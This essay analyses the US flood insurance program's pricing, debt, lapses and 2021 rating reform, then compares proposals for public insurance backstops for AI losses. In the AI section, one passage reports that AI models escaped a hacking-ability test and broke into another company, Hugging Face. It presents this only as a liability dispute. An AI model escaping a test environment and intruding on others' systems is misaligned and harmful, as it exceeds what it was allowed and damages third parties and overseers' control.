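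The historical percentages are for total damage, not just insured homes, and modern household grants are too small to cover nearly half of a large loss, which suggests that aid would have cost less than the Agnes figure implies. But without the program's building rules, Congress would probably have had more damage to relieve.

The program also didn't replace disaster aid. The White House request to cancel $16 billion of the program's debt also included $12.77 billion for FEMA's disaster relief fund. Congress helped flooded owners even though many of them had no insurance.

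Van Doren is probably right that the program saved taxpayers money if the alternative was aid as generous as it was in 1972. This is less clear if the alternative was modest grants. Policyholders, unlike grant recipients, paid most of the program's costs themselves, but they could also count on much larger payments. A flood insurer that charged full-risk premiums would have cost taxpayers less than either the program or modest grants.

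### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

FEMA made its first large reinsurance purchase in January 2017, eight months before Harvey. It paid 25 reinsurers $150 million to cover 26% of a single flood's losses between $4 billion and $8 billion (FEMA, 2017). Harvey's claims exceeded $8 billion, so the program collected the maximum, $1.042 billion. The payout reduced what the program had to borrow but covered only a small part of the storm's cost.

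The reinsurance hasn't paid out since. Between 2017 and 2024 the program paid premiums of about $1.36 billion, by the yearly figures in FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program's Reinsurance Program*, and it paid another $139.9 million for 2025. (The Congressional Research Service's *The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), Reinsurance, and Catastrophe Bonds* (2024) gives a higher total, $2.275 billion by May 2024, which may include the cost of catastrophe bonds.)

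Reinsurers normally charge more than they expect to pay out, so a net cost doesn't mean that FEMA made a mistake. Buying reinsurance lets the program pay for part of a catastrophe in advance, when it can still include the cost in premiums, and makes it less likely to need a loan. This benefit is smaller for a government program than for a private insurer, because the Treasury can always lend. Reinsurance also doesn't reduce existing debt.

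In 2018 FEMA also began using catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money for three years and earn a return, but they lose some or all of that money if a named storm causes flood claims above an agreed amount. FEMA had arranged seven of these deals by 2024.

The program's total cover has since shrunk, from $2.928 billion before the 2021 hurricane season (FEMA, 2021) to $1.92 billion before the 2024 season. Reinsurance rose from $619.5 million in 2024 to $757.8 million in 2025 (FEMA, 2025), but FEMA stopped work on a new catastrophe bond that year and older bonds were expiring. On the terms FEMA lists, total cover fell to about $1.6 billion for the 2025 season. No purchase of reinsurance for 2026 had come to light by March. Without one, only the 2024 bond, worth about $575 million, would cover the 2026 storms.

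Cost may be one reason. In 2017 the program paid about 14 cents per dollar of reinsurance for losses above $4 billion. In 2025 it paid about 18 cents, even though the coverage started only when losses passed $7 billion, which happens less often.

The cover also applies to only one flood at a time, so FEMA couldn't combine the claims from Helene and Milton to reach a threshold. But Artemis' *FloodSmart Re cat bonds extended further* reports an estimate of a little over $7 billion for Helene's losses alone, and some bondholders may lose money when FEMA settles the figure. The notes at risk are worth only about $91 million, while the program borrowed $2 billion.

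### Thirty-six short extensions

Congress has to renew the program's authority to sell insurance. The last long-term renewal ran out at the end of September 2017, in the same weeks as the debt crisis. Since then Congress has passed 36 short extensions, according to Hemenway's *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (2026). One, in March 2022, lasted four days.

Congress has sometimes missed the deadline. The program lapsed for three days in January 2018 and for a few hours in February 2018 and March 2024. The longest lapse lasted 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, during the government shutdown. Another began when funding expired on January 30, 2026, and had not ended by the afternoon of February 2, according to Insurance Journal's *Opportunity for Private Flood Insurers With Threat of Another NFIP Lapse* (2026). Congress restored the program soon afterwards.

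During a lapse, FEMA can't sell or renew policies, and buyers who need flood insurance for a mortgage may be unable to close. A month-long lapse in June 2010 delayed or cancelled an estimated 1,400 home sales a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* (2025). The largest private company selling the program's policies left in 2011, reportedly because the lapses and short renewals were too much trouble. In 2025, some lenders stopped requiring flood insurance until the program reopened.

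FEMA can still pay claims during a lapse, but only with the money it has. The borrowing limit falls from $30.425 billion to $1 billion. The program already owes far more than that, so it presumably can't borrow. The 2025 lapse began during hurricane season, less than two weeks after the program reported $1.7 billion in cash. A storm like Helene could have used that up and left owners waiting to be paid. But the program paid only $19 million in claims in the last three months of 2025.

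Short deadlines haven't made Congress reform the program. A lapse immediately hurts home buyers, estate agents and lenders, so they all want an extension. Members who want higher premiums and members who want lower ones can both vote for an extension because it leaves the premiums and the debt as they are. H.R. 5484, a bill that would renew the program for five years and cap annual premium increases, has stalled because lawmakers can't agree on the details.

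In September 2026 Congress extended the program's authority to December 11 as part of a stopgap funding law (NAHB, *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11*, 2026). Congress had not passed another extension by December 7, according to Simpson's *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week* (2026).

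## The new pricing system of 2021 and its limits

Congress kept putting off a decision about flood insurance prices after 2017, and FEMA changed the prices without one. In October 2021 the agency began using Risk Rating 2.0, which rates each building separately. New customers paid the new prices at once. From April 2022, existing policies moved to the new system as they came up for renewal, and a year later it covered them all.

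### How FEMA prices a building now

FEMA now bases premiums on the features of each building instead of its flood zone. According to GAO's 2023 review of the system, FEMA considers the building's distance from the water that could flood it and its height above that water. It also considers the foundation, the number of floors, the height of the first floor, the type of construction and the position of machinery, so moving the furnace upstairs can lower the premium. The cost of rebuilding, the amount of cover and the deductible also affect the premium.

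The prices come from catastrophe models, which simulate possible floods and the damage they would do. FEMA sorted the country's single-family homes into groups with similar features and ran them through several models, some commercial and some built on government data, because no single model works well in every situation. This gave an average yearly loss. FEMA set a target for the program's total premiums by adding to that loss its running costs, the net cost of reinsurance and a charge for the risk it keeps. It then divided the target among buildings according to their features.

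Simulation corrects the main flaw of the historical average loss year, because prices then reflect possible catastrophes that have not yet happened. FEMA still checked the modelled losses against claims from 1992 to mid-2018 and made adjustments where the two disagreed. Those 26 years include Katrina, Sandy and Harvey, but they are far too few to show whether the models estimate losses from the rarest floods accurately.

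The new prices also account for the value of the house and for kinds of flooding that the old ones left out, including heavy rain and coastal erosion. FEMA used to charge the same for $250,000 of coverage on a $250,000 house as on a $5 million one, although a flood that damages 5% of each costs the program $12,500 for the first and $250,000 for the second. Owners of modest houses had therefore been overpaying, and many of them were among the 19% of policyholders whose premiums fell immediately.

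Grandfathered rates ended as a pricing rule because zones no longer set prices, so owners had no old zone's price to keep. Owners who had a grandfathered or subsidised rate started from the premium they were already paying, which now rises each year until it reaches the full-risk level. Owners whom a new map moves into a high-risk zone can still get a similar discount if they buy insurance within a year. The maps still determine who must buy flood insurance and where the building rules apply.

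In September 2021, FEMA thought about 22% of its policies were paying less than full risk. By December 2022, under the new system, the figure was 66%. GAO concludes that the old rates had badly underestimated the risk. This conclusion depends on the new models being roughly right, but CBO's 2017 estimate, which also used commercial models, had suggested that rates were too low.

### A reform without a vote

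FEMA did not need a new law to make these changes, because existing law already required it to calculate premiums on actuarial principles and let it define the classes of risk. It is hard to imagine Congress voting for higher premiums again so soon after the reversal of 2014. Even under the old system, FEMA could have raised most premiums by up to 18% a year, but it often lacked the elevation data to tell when a particular owner's premium had reached the right level.

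But the agency couldn't change what Congress had fixed, including two charges on top of the premium. GAO gives the example of a house whose owner paid $1,017 before the reform and whose full-risk premium is $2,200. In the first year, FEMA could charge a premium of $1,200. The owner also paid a reserve fund charge of 18% of that premium ($216), the $25 surcharge from the 2014 Act and a $47 fee, for a total of $1,488.

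A neighbour with the same risk who already paid the full $2,200 would owe $396 to the reserve fund, nearly twice as much. That neighbour would also pay for catastrophes twice, because the full-risk premium already includes a charge for them. GAO wants Congress to fold both charges into the premium.

FEMA has more control over another cross-subsidy. It gives discounts of 5 to 45% to policyholders in communities that do more than the minimum to manage floods, and covers the cost by charging other policyholders in the same state more. The law requires some discount but doesn't set its size. Of the 19 activities that earn the discount, 15, including public information campaigns, do nothing to reduce damage to the buildings the program currently insures.

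### Working through the 18% cap

The most important limit is the cap on yearly premium increases, which is 18% for most main homes. Suppose an owner pays $400 a year to insure a house whose full-risk premium is $1,000. The table shows how long the owner takes to reach the full-risk premium if it stays at $1,000, and if it grows by 5% a year.

| Yearly increases so far | Most the cap allows | Gap if full price stays at $1,000 | Full price growing 5% a year | Gap with growth |
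|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | $600 | $1,000 | $600 |
| 1 | $472 | $528 | $1,050 | $578 |
| 2 | $557 | $443 | $1,103 | $546 |
| 3 | $657 | $343 | $1,158 | $500 |
| 4 | $776 | $224 | $1,216 | $440 |
| 5 | $915 | $85 | $1,276 | $361 |
| 6 | $1,080 | None | $1,340 | $260 |
| 7 | $1,274 | None | $1,407 | $133 |
| 8 | $1,504 | None | $1,477 | None |

The owner reaches the full price after six increases if that price stands still and after eight if it grows. Counting from the first increase, the program undercharges by a total of about $1,620 in the first case and about $2,820 in the second. The difference is larger than the two extra years suggest because the early gaps close so slowly when the full price is growing.

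If an owner pays a share *s* of the full-risk premium and that premium grows at a yearly rate *g*, the number of 18% yearly increases needed to reach the full premium is ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(1.18/(1 + *g*)), rounded up. An owner who pays a quarter of the full premium needs nine increases if it doesn't grow and 12 if it grows by 5% a year. If it grew by 18% a year, the owner would never catch up. GAO projects that flood risk itself will grow by only about 0.3% a year, so growth of 5% would have to come mainly from rising repair costs.

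### The remaining shortfall

In December 2022 the median policyholder paid $689 a year, including fees, while the median full-risk price was $1,288. About 9% of policies needed increases of 300% or more. GAO estimated that 95% of policies would reach full-risk premiums by 2037 and virtually all of them by 2049. Until then the program would collect $26.7 billion less than it should, which is more than it owes the Treasury.

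A different cap would change these figures a great deal. With a cap of 9% a year, which members of Congress have proposed, the transition would take 34 years instead of 15 and the shortfall would reach $69 billion. With a cap of 25% for everyone, the transition would take 11 years and the shortfall would be $18 billion.

GAO has not published a new estimate. In March 2026, one of its directors repeated the 2037 date and the $26.7 billion to a House subcommittee in *Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley, 2026). Premiums have risen since 2022. Claims Journal's *Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance* (2026) puts the typical policy at $1,100 a year, up roughly 90% in five years. But full-risk premiums have probably risen as well, so it isn't clear how much of the gap has closed.

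The shortfall still doesn't appear in the federal budget. In its 2024 budget request, FEMA asked Congress for a yearly payment to cover the discounts. The agency can now calculate their cost because it has a full-risk premium for every policy.

### Who dropped their insurance

Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, measured how owners responded to the new prices. They sorted ZIP codes into four groups by how far the median premium had to rise from its September 2022 level to reflect the full risk. They compared the other groups with the lowest, where the premium had to rise by at most 8%. They counted policies monthly until October 2024, controlling for lasting differences between ZIP codes and for anything that affected a whole county at once, such as a recent flood.

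| Rise needed to reach the full-risk premium | Fall in new policies | Fall in existing policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 34% | 11% | 5% |
| 34 to 94% | 24% | 9% |
| More than 94% | 39% | 13% |

New policies probably fell further because new customers pay the full price at once, while the cap limits increases for existing ones. The fall in new policies seemed to level off after a year or two. Existing policies were still falling when the study ended, and their premiums were due to keep rising for years.

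Flood insurance coverage fell more in poorer places. Where premiums had to rise the most, new policies fell by 60% in the poorest quarter of ZIP codes and 32% in the richest quarter. Existing policies fell by 17% in the poorest quarter and 10% in the richest.

The comparison group also had small price changes, so these figures don't give the total effect of the reform. The researchers also couldn't follow the people who left, some of whom moved house and some of whom bought private insurance. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the program lost 224,000 residential policies while private insurers gained 75,000. Even if every new private customer had come from the program, 149,000 policies would not have been replaced.

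The program was shrinking before the new prices took effect. According to GAO's October 2026 report on flood coverage, it had 5.5 million policies in 2010 and 4.5 million in 2026. ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it* (2026) reports a loss of roughly 500,000 policies in the last five years, which would be about half of that decline. GAO says that growth in private insurance has offset the decline since 2010. But by its own figures, private insurers had about 14% of all policies in 2025, or somewhat over 700,000, so they can't have replaced all of the million policies lost.

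### Accurate prices in a voluntary pool

Higher prices bring in more money. After two increases of 18%, an owner pays 39% more than before. If 13% of these owners leave, the program still collects about 21% more from the group, as long as the others don't cut their cover. In 2006, Marron expected higher premiums to raise much less, partly because he thought many owners would reduce their cover. The new study didn't measure such reductions. So the reform seems to be helping the program's finances while leaving fewer people insured.

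Dan Charlson of Lake Charles, Louisiana, dropped his policy after the price rose from about $900 to $4,000. He told the Associated Press that he had flooded only once in 50 years. If his house continues to flood that rarely, the insurance was a bad deal at the new price unless a flood would cost him around $200,000.

But 50 years is a short record for one house. If the true chance of a flood were 4% a year, he would have had a 40% chance of seeing at most one in that time. If a flood caused $88,700 in damage, the average claim paid to homeowners over the past decade, his expected loss at that 4% chance would be about $3,500 a year, close to the price he refused. He can't tell from his experience whether FEMA's models are wrong, though he understandably trusted it more than the models.

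When owners like him leave the program, they bear most of their flood losses themselves, though economists worry that the losses will return to taxpayers as disaster aid. FEMA's aid has averaged $3,500 per homeowner over the past decade, according to GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It*. If an uninsured house floods once in 25 years and the owner gets $3,500 each time, the aid costs an average of $140 a year. The house in GAO's earlier example had a premium $1,000 below its full-risk price in the first year under the new system, so insuring it cost the program $1,000 that year. Counting only these two costs, taxpayers save money when the owner leaves. The total shortfall in GAO's model also drops, from $26.7 billion to $19 billion, if 6% of discounted policyholders leave each year.

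This calculation omits federal disaster loans and any special relief that Congress passes after a large flood. Such relief becomes more likely as the number of uninsured voters grows. The calculation also leaves out the effects on families. After the July 2022 floods in eastern Kentucky, Ronald Conley, an uninsured homeowner, could not move back into his home until September 2026, partly because a second flood in 2025 delayed the repairs. Only about 2% of properties in the flooded area had flood insurance.

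Pricing each house for its own risk removes the weakness of a cross-subsidy, because an owner who pays the full-risk premium can leave without making the remaining policies more expensive, apart from shared costs such as interest on the debt. But some policies are still underpriced, and private insurers have no reason to take them.

In May 2026, the FEMA Review Council, which President Trump created in January 2025, recommended moving policies to private insurers. Customers might have to accept a private policy if it cost no more than 10% above the program's full-risk premium. The Congressional Research Service warns that private insurers could take the safer houses and leave the program with the most flood-prone ones, many of them still insured at discounted premiums.

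### The lawsuit and the complaints about secrecy

Ten states, led by Louisiana, sued FEMA in June 2023 over the new system. They argued that it conflicts with the program's purpose of offering insurance at reasonable rates, and that FEMA should have given formal notice and invited public comment before adopting it. Florida and Texas joined the suit, as did the inland states of Idaho, Montana and the Dakotas. CBS News reported that the government accused the states of exaggerating the increases and pointed to the 19% of premiums that fell.

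In March 2024 Judge Darrel Papillion let the case continue but refused to suspend the new prices because he thought a suspension would do more harm than good, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Louisiana's challenge to new flood insurance rates can move forward, judge rules*. The dispute no longer follows the usual party lines. The Biden administration launched the system, using data that FEMA had gathered partly during Trump's first term. By August 2026 Trump's Justice Department had asked the judge to dismiss the suit by the ten Republican attorneys general, as Frank (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Fights Republican Effort To Lower Flood Insurance Costs*.

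By acting without Congress, FEMA avoided a vote it might have lost, but it also let opponents say that nobody had consulted them. If the states win their argument about public comment, FEMA may have to adopt the system again through a formal process, though this would not change the expected losses.

Other critics doubt the prices themselves. Troy Carter, a Democratic congressman from New Orleans, told The Advocate that GAO had wrongly treated FEMA's method as the only way to calculate the risk. He is right that other methods are possible, and different catastrophe models can price the same house quite differently. This is a reason to test FEMA's figures, but it doesn't show that they are too high.

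Owners also find the new prices harder to check. Under the old system they could find their zone on a public map, even if the map was inaccurate. FEMA has published details of its methods, but GAO found that FEMA had not given them to policyholders. GAO also asked FEMA for a yearly report on whether its premiums are adequate and how likely the program is to borrow again.

### Helping with the bill

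The cap is a poor way to help people who can't afford insurance. It gives the largest discounts to the owners whose old premiums were furthest below what their risk warranted, whatever their income, and the discounts disappear as premiums rise. GAO would replace it with aid based on income, which Congress would pay for openly.

GAO estimated the cost of two versions of income-based premium assistance. In the first, the government pays whatever part of the premium exceeds 1% or 2% of a household's income, up to an income limit. A family earning $40,000 with a $900 premium would pay $400 under the 1% version, and the government would pay $500. In the second, the government pays a fixed share that is larger for poorer households. If the same family earned half its area's median income, it would get 80% off and pay $180. In the first year, the income-cap version would cost between $585 million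 and $2 billion, depending on the limits, and the fixed-share version would cost about $1.3 billion. GAO put the cost of the existing discounts at $3.9 billion for 2023.

Much of the saving comes from charging the full-risk premium at once to owners who earn too much to qualify for the aid, because GAO assumed that the aid would replace the cap. Home buyers faced the same kind of increase in 2013 under a policy that Congress adopted and then reversed.

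Aid can also weaken the incentive to protect a house. In GAO's first version, the family pays $400 whether its premium is $900 or $3,000, so it saves nothing by raising the house unless the premium falls below $400. In the second, it saves only 20 cents for every dollar the premium falls. GAO suggests combining aid with grants or cheap loans for flood protection. Three Gulf Coast senators worried that FEMA might pay for the aid out of other people's premiums. They said in a letter carried by InsuranceNewsNet that this would bring back the cross-subsidies the new system was supposed to end. Paying for the aid from the general budget would avoid that problem, but by February 2026 Congress had not passed such a program.

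### Requiring more people to buy

The other way to stop a voluntary pool from shrinking is to require more owners to buy insurance. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to have FEMA consider every source of flooding, including heavy rain, when deciding which owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance. About 13 million high-risk properties lie outside the zones where the requirement now applies. In the Kentucky floods of 2022, only 18% of the affected buildings were inside those zones. GAO also wants lenders to give borrowers a flood insurance quote, FEMA to publish each property's flood risk, and Congress to raise the $250,000 coverage limit for a house.

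The requirement has some effect. An estimated 43% of properties inside the high-risk zones have flood insurance, compared with 2% outside, though people inside the zones also have more reason to buy it. If the 13 million properties were insured at the same rate as those inside the zones, about 5.6 million would have insurance, more than the program covers today.

Even with the purchase requirement, more than half of the properties in the flood zones have no flood insurance. Gourevitch and colleagues expected the requirement to keep owners from dropping their policies when premiums rose, but the number of policies fell by about as much inside the zones as outside.

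In 2021 GAO asked Congress to have FEMA study how better risk data could improve the purchase requirement, but by February 2026 Congress had passed no law to do so. A wider requirement would be harder to pass because it would make millions of owners buy flood insurance for the first time. The cap limits increases for existing customers, but most new customers pay the full-risk premium from the first day.

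## Proposals for public cover of AI losses, 2024 to 2026

Private insurers had stopped covering floods by the end of 1928, and the federal government took 40 years to replace them. Researchers and policy groups are proposing public cover for AI losses while private insurers are still deciding whether to stop covering them.

### What insurers are excluding

State regulators approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 news report cited by CSIS. More than 60 insurance groups have filed such requests, mostly using standard wording that became available in January 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover for a lawsuit because the complaint mentioned AI.

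An insurer with approval to exclude AI losses may choose not to do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to. Two RAND researchers who read insurers' filings found that most of the market had not declared a position on AI, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. A policy that doesn't mention AI may well cover an AI loss, but the insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer can't be sure of being covered until they make a claim.

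Some insurers openly sell AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used insurers' public materials to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several products covered familiar failures, such as a chatbot that invents facts, but none covered the correlated losses that would follow if one widely used model failed at many companies at once.

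### The gap between cover and claims

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle copyright claims, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also warns in its IPO prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Specialist AI insurers usually limit cover to between $25 million and $50 million per customer.

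These figures support public cover less than they seem to, because copyright claims arise from how a company chose to get its training data, while the main proposals for public cover are about catastrophes. The largest developers can also pay big claims from their own money or their investors'. The argument for public money is stronger for much larger losses. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion.

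Developers' customers are more exposed. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. If the model's mistake injured a patient, a clinic that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000 from OpenAI. If the clinic's own insurer excludes AI, the clinic must pay the rest itself.

Other victims have no contract with the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and by September OpenAI had not agreed. Such disputes may become more common, because the Trump administration now favours using legal liability to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland,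 2026).

### The nuclear and terrorism schemes

Most proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power or the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Both protect the public against very large losses, but neither charges for risk the way the flood program now does.

The Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents first with ordinary insurance, then with a shared industry layer of about $13 billion, and then with a government backstop. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, and reactor operators are charged for it only after an accident.

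The government originally charged nuclear plant operators a fee in return for promising to pay. It multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so operators paid the same fee for two reactors of the same size even if one was much better run. Trout pointed out in 2024 that an operator could reduce the fee only by designing a smaller reactor. Congress later phased out this part of the scheme and made the industry carry more of the risk.

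The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in the relevant premiums and faces $1.2 billion of claims from an attack. It pays a $200 million deductible and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The Treasury pays the other $800 million and later recovers some or all of it through the surcharge on commercial policies. A business in a likely target area pays the surcharge at the same rate as one in a small town.

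| Scheme | Charge in advance | What the charge depends on | Who repays the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood program | Yearly premium | Each building's estimated risk, with a cap on increases | Policyholders, unless Congress cancels the debt |
| Nuclear indemnity, before its phase-out | Fee for each plant | Maximum power output | No one, beyond the fees |
| Terrorism program | None | – | Commercial policyholders, through a surcharge |

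The terrorism program also wouldn't cover most AI failures, because it covers only attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. The think tank FDD (2026) made a similar point about cyberattacks in a comment to the Treasury and asked for a separate federal reinsurance program for them. A faulty model that gives thousands of patients the wrong diagnosis isn't terrorism, so the government would need a new law to cover it.

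Both schemes got companies to buy more private insurance. But Trout cites evidence that the terrorism program made insurers take more risk than insurers did under similar programs in other rich countries.

### A fee for every training run

Trout's 2024 proposal, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, would have the government indemnify developers directly. Anyone using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the computing power used and be adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's methods.

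A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts would estimate the probability of each in a regular survey. Trout gives no sample prices. For illustration, if the experts thought a model of a certain size had a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 million.

The experts would include people at the companies paying the fees, who have a reason to say the risk is low. To address this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts predicted.

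Suppose 40% of the experts say that a model's risk is above some level, but on average they predicted that only 25% would. The score for that answer is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The opposite answer scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. The method relies on people tending to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Each expert should therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, so answering honestly gives the highest expected score as long as most of the others are honest too.

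A developer might still gain more from a lower fee than from the bonus. Trout suggests making the bonus very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its competitors' fees, so it would have no reason to understate the risk unless the companies colluded. He would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. These rules address dishonest answers, but experts can also make mistakes.

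The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing.

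### Developers insuring each other

By December 2025, Trout was recommending that developers insure each other. He proposed a law requiring the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, such as an AI system disabling critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, an arrangement several large technology companies use for other risks.

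Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they couldn't agree, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price.

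In a mutual, one member's carelessness costs the others money, so members have a reason to check each other's work. Dattani says in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that a mutual would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout also thinks specialist insurers can judge rare risks better than governments. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right.

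*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026 by Trout and 36 co-authors, proposes adding a government backstop above the mutual. In return, the government could require security measures, more transparency and a contribution from premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models. The report leaves the details, including the price of the backstop, to later work.

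Trout and three of his co-authors, including Dattani, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Other co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the insurance broker Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI, universities and non-profits. They may not all agree with every claim in the report. Trout did the research for his December article before he joined the company and without its funding. Still, an AI insurer could benefit from a law requiring companies to buy insurance, and an AI developer could benefit if the government pays for its worst accidents.

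### A backstop built in stages

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but collect evidence before using it. The government would start with a national database of AI incidents, and state regulators would work out which AI losses businesses can't insure. Without that information, CSIS warns, Congress would be authorising a backstop "in the dark". CSIS prefers Price-Anderson's layered cover to the terrorism insurance program because the industry pays before the government does.

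CSIS mentions a possible version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool were $20 billion, the parties would share losses like this:

| Total loss | Private cover | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | None |
| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |

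The AI industry pool would be harder to fill than the nuclear one. Roughly a hundred American reactors share the nuclear pool's $13 billion, at about $130 million each. If five frontier developers shared a $20 billion pool, each would owe $4 billion. If the disaster bankrupted the developer that caused it, the other four would owe $5 billion each, possibly just as their customers and investors were losing confidence in AI.

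Deciding when the government has to pay would also be harder. A nuclear accident happens at one known site, but a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance what counts as a model failure, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies them. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war. That dispute, over about $1.4 billion, lasted until January 2024.

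CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if AI turns out to be insurable, because the government would never have to pay. But Congress can't know in advance whether AI will be insurable. If a backstop has a 1% chance each year of paying out $50 billion, its expected cost is $500 million a year, even if it goes decades without a claim.

The CSIS paper and the July report aren't fully independent, so their agreement shouldn't count as two separate groups reaching the same conclusion. The non-profit Fathom paid for the CSIS paper, which also recommends Fathom's idea of licensed organisations that check AI systems. A Fathom employee co-wrote the July report, which the CSIS paper cites in support of several recommendations.

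### Smaller steps and other plans

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, proposes that the government have insurers estimate their losses from severe AI risks, as it already does for terrorism. This wouldn't require a new pool. Each year the Treasury makes most insurers in the terrorism program estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. In one part of the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel over several data centres. An AI exercise would give Congress some estimates before it promised any money, though insurers' estimates of an unprecedented event could all be wrong in the same way.

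*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a framework similar to the nuclear scheme, so that victims get compensation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance on the nuclear model.

China is further along. In March 2026, four government bodies called for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, starting with pilots in three regions. The system's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of these technologies, whereas Trout wants insurance to make developers more careful.

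### How much the proposals discuss flood insurance

The flood program gets very little attention in this debate. Trout's 2024 proposal and the CSIS paper don't discuss it. The section on government backstops in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes its examples from nuclear power and terrorism, and Leung and colleagues also cite terrorism insurance as the precedent for a backstop.

Trout's December 2025 article is the exception, though it spends only a few lines on the subject. He argues that governments can reduce charity hazard by charging premiums that reflect risk, but struggle to do so. As evidence, he cites the flood program's "pricing and financing difficulties". He judges the terrorism and nuclear schemes "even worse" because they don't try to price risk.

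He is right about how the schemes set their charges, because even the flood program's old rates partly reflected risk. But pricing risk badly doesn't always lead to debt. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a little money, while the flood program owes the Treasury $22.525 billion. The main difference so far is that floods have produced catastrophic claims and American reactors haven't.

Among the three American schemes, only the flood program has charged premiums for decades and then had to pay for several catastrophes. It is therefore the best evidence of what happens when a government sets a price for rare disasters and they then occur. The neglect of the program is understandable, since AI developers are more like nuclear operators than homeowners.

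### The sceptics

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. If they are right, a public pool created now could compete with private insurers while they are learning to price the risk. Their argument is stronger for ordinary claims than for a failure that hits thousands of companies at once, which insurers have so far avoided covering.

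Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance would make AI much safer. They studied cyber insurance and found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage companies from deploying AI too widely, because a company that uses more AI would pay more. This would reduce total risk but give a developer little reason to make any particular model safer.

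Leung and colleagues accept that the largest correlated losses may be too big for private insurers, but they don't expect a government backstop soon. They compared six ways of handling such losses and ranked them by how soon each was likely to appear. Contracts in which developers cover some of their customers' legal claims came first, because they already exist. Mutuals and similar arrangements came third, and a government backstop came last. A backstop could pay the most, but it had the highest moral hazard and the "weakest near-term political economy", because no AI disaster had yet forced governments to act.

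Governments have mostly created public backstops after disasters. Congress created the terrorism program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Britain set up a similar scheme in 1993 after bombings in London. But Congress passed Price-Anderson in 1957, before any major accident at a commercial American reactor, because insurers and power companies had made clear that they wouldn't go ahead without government support. AI developers have less of this leverage because they are already building and selling their models without a backstop.

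## Which pricing failures an AI pool would repeat

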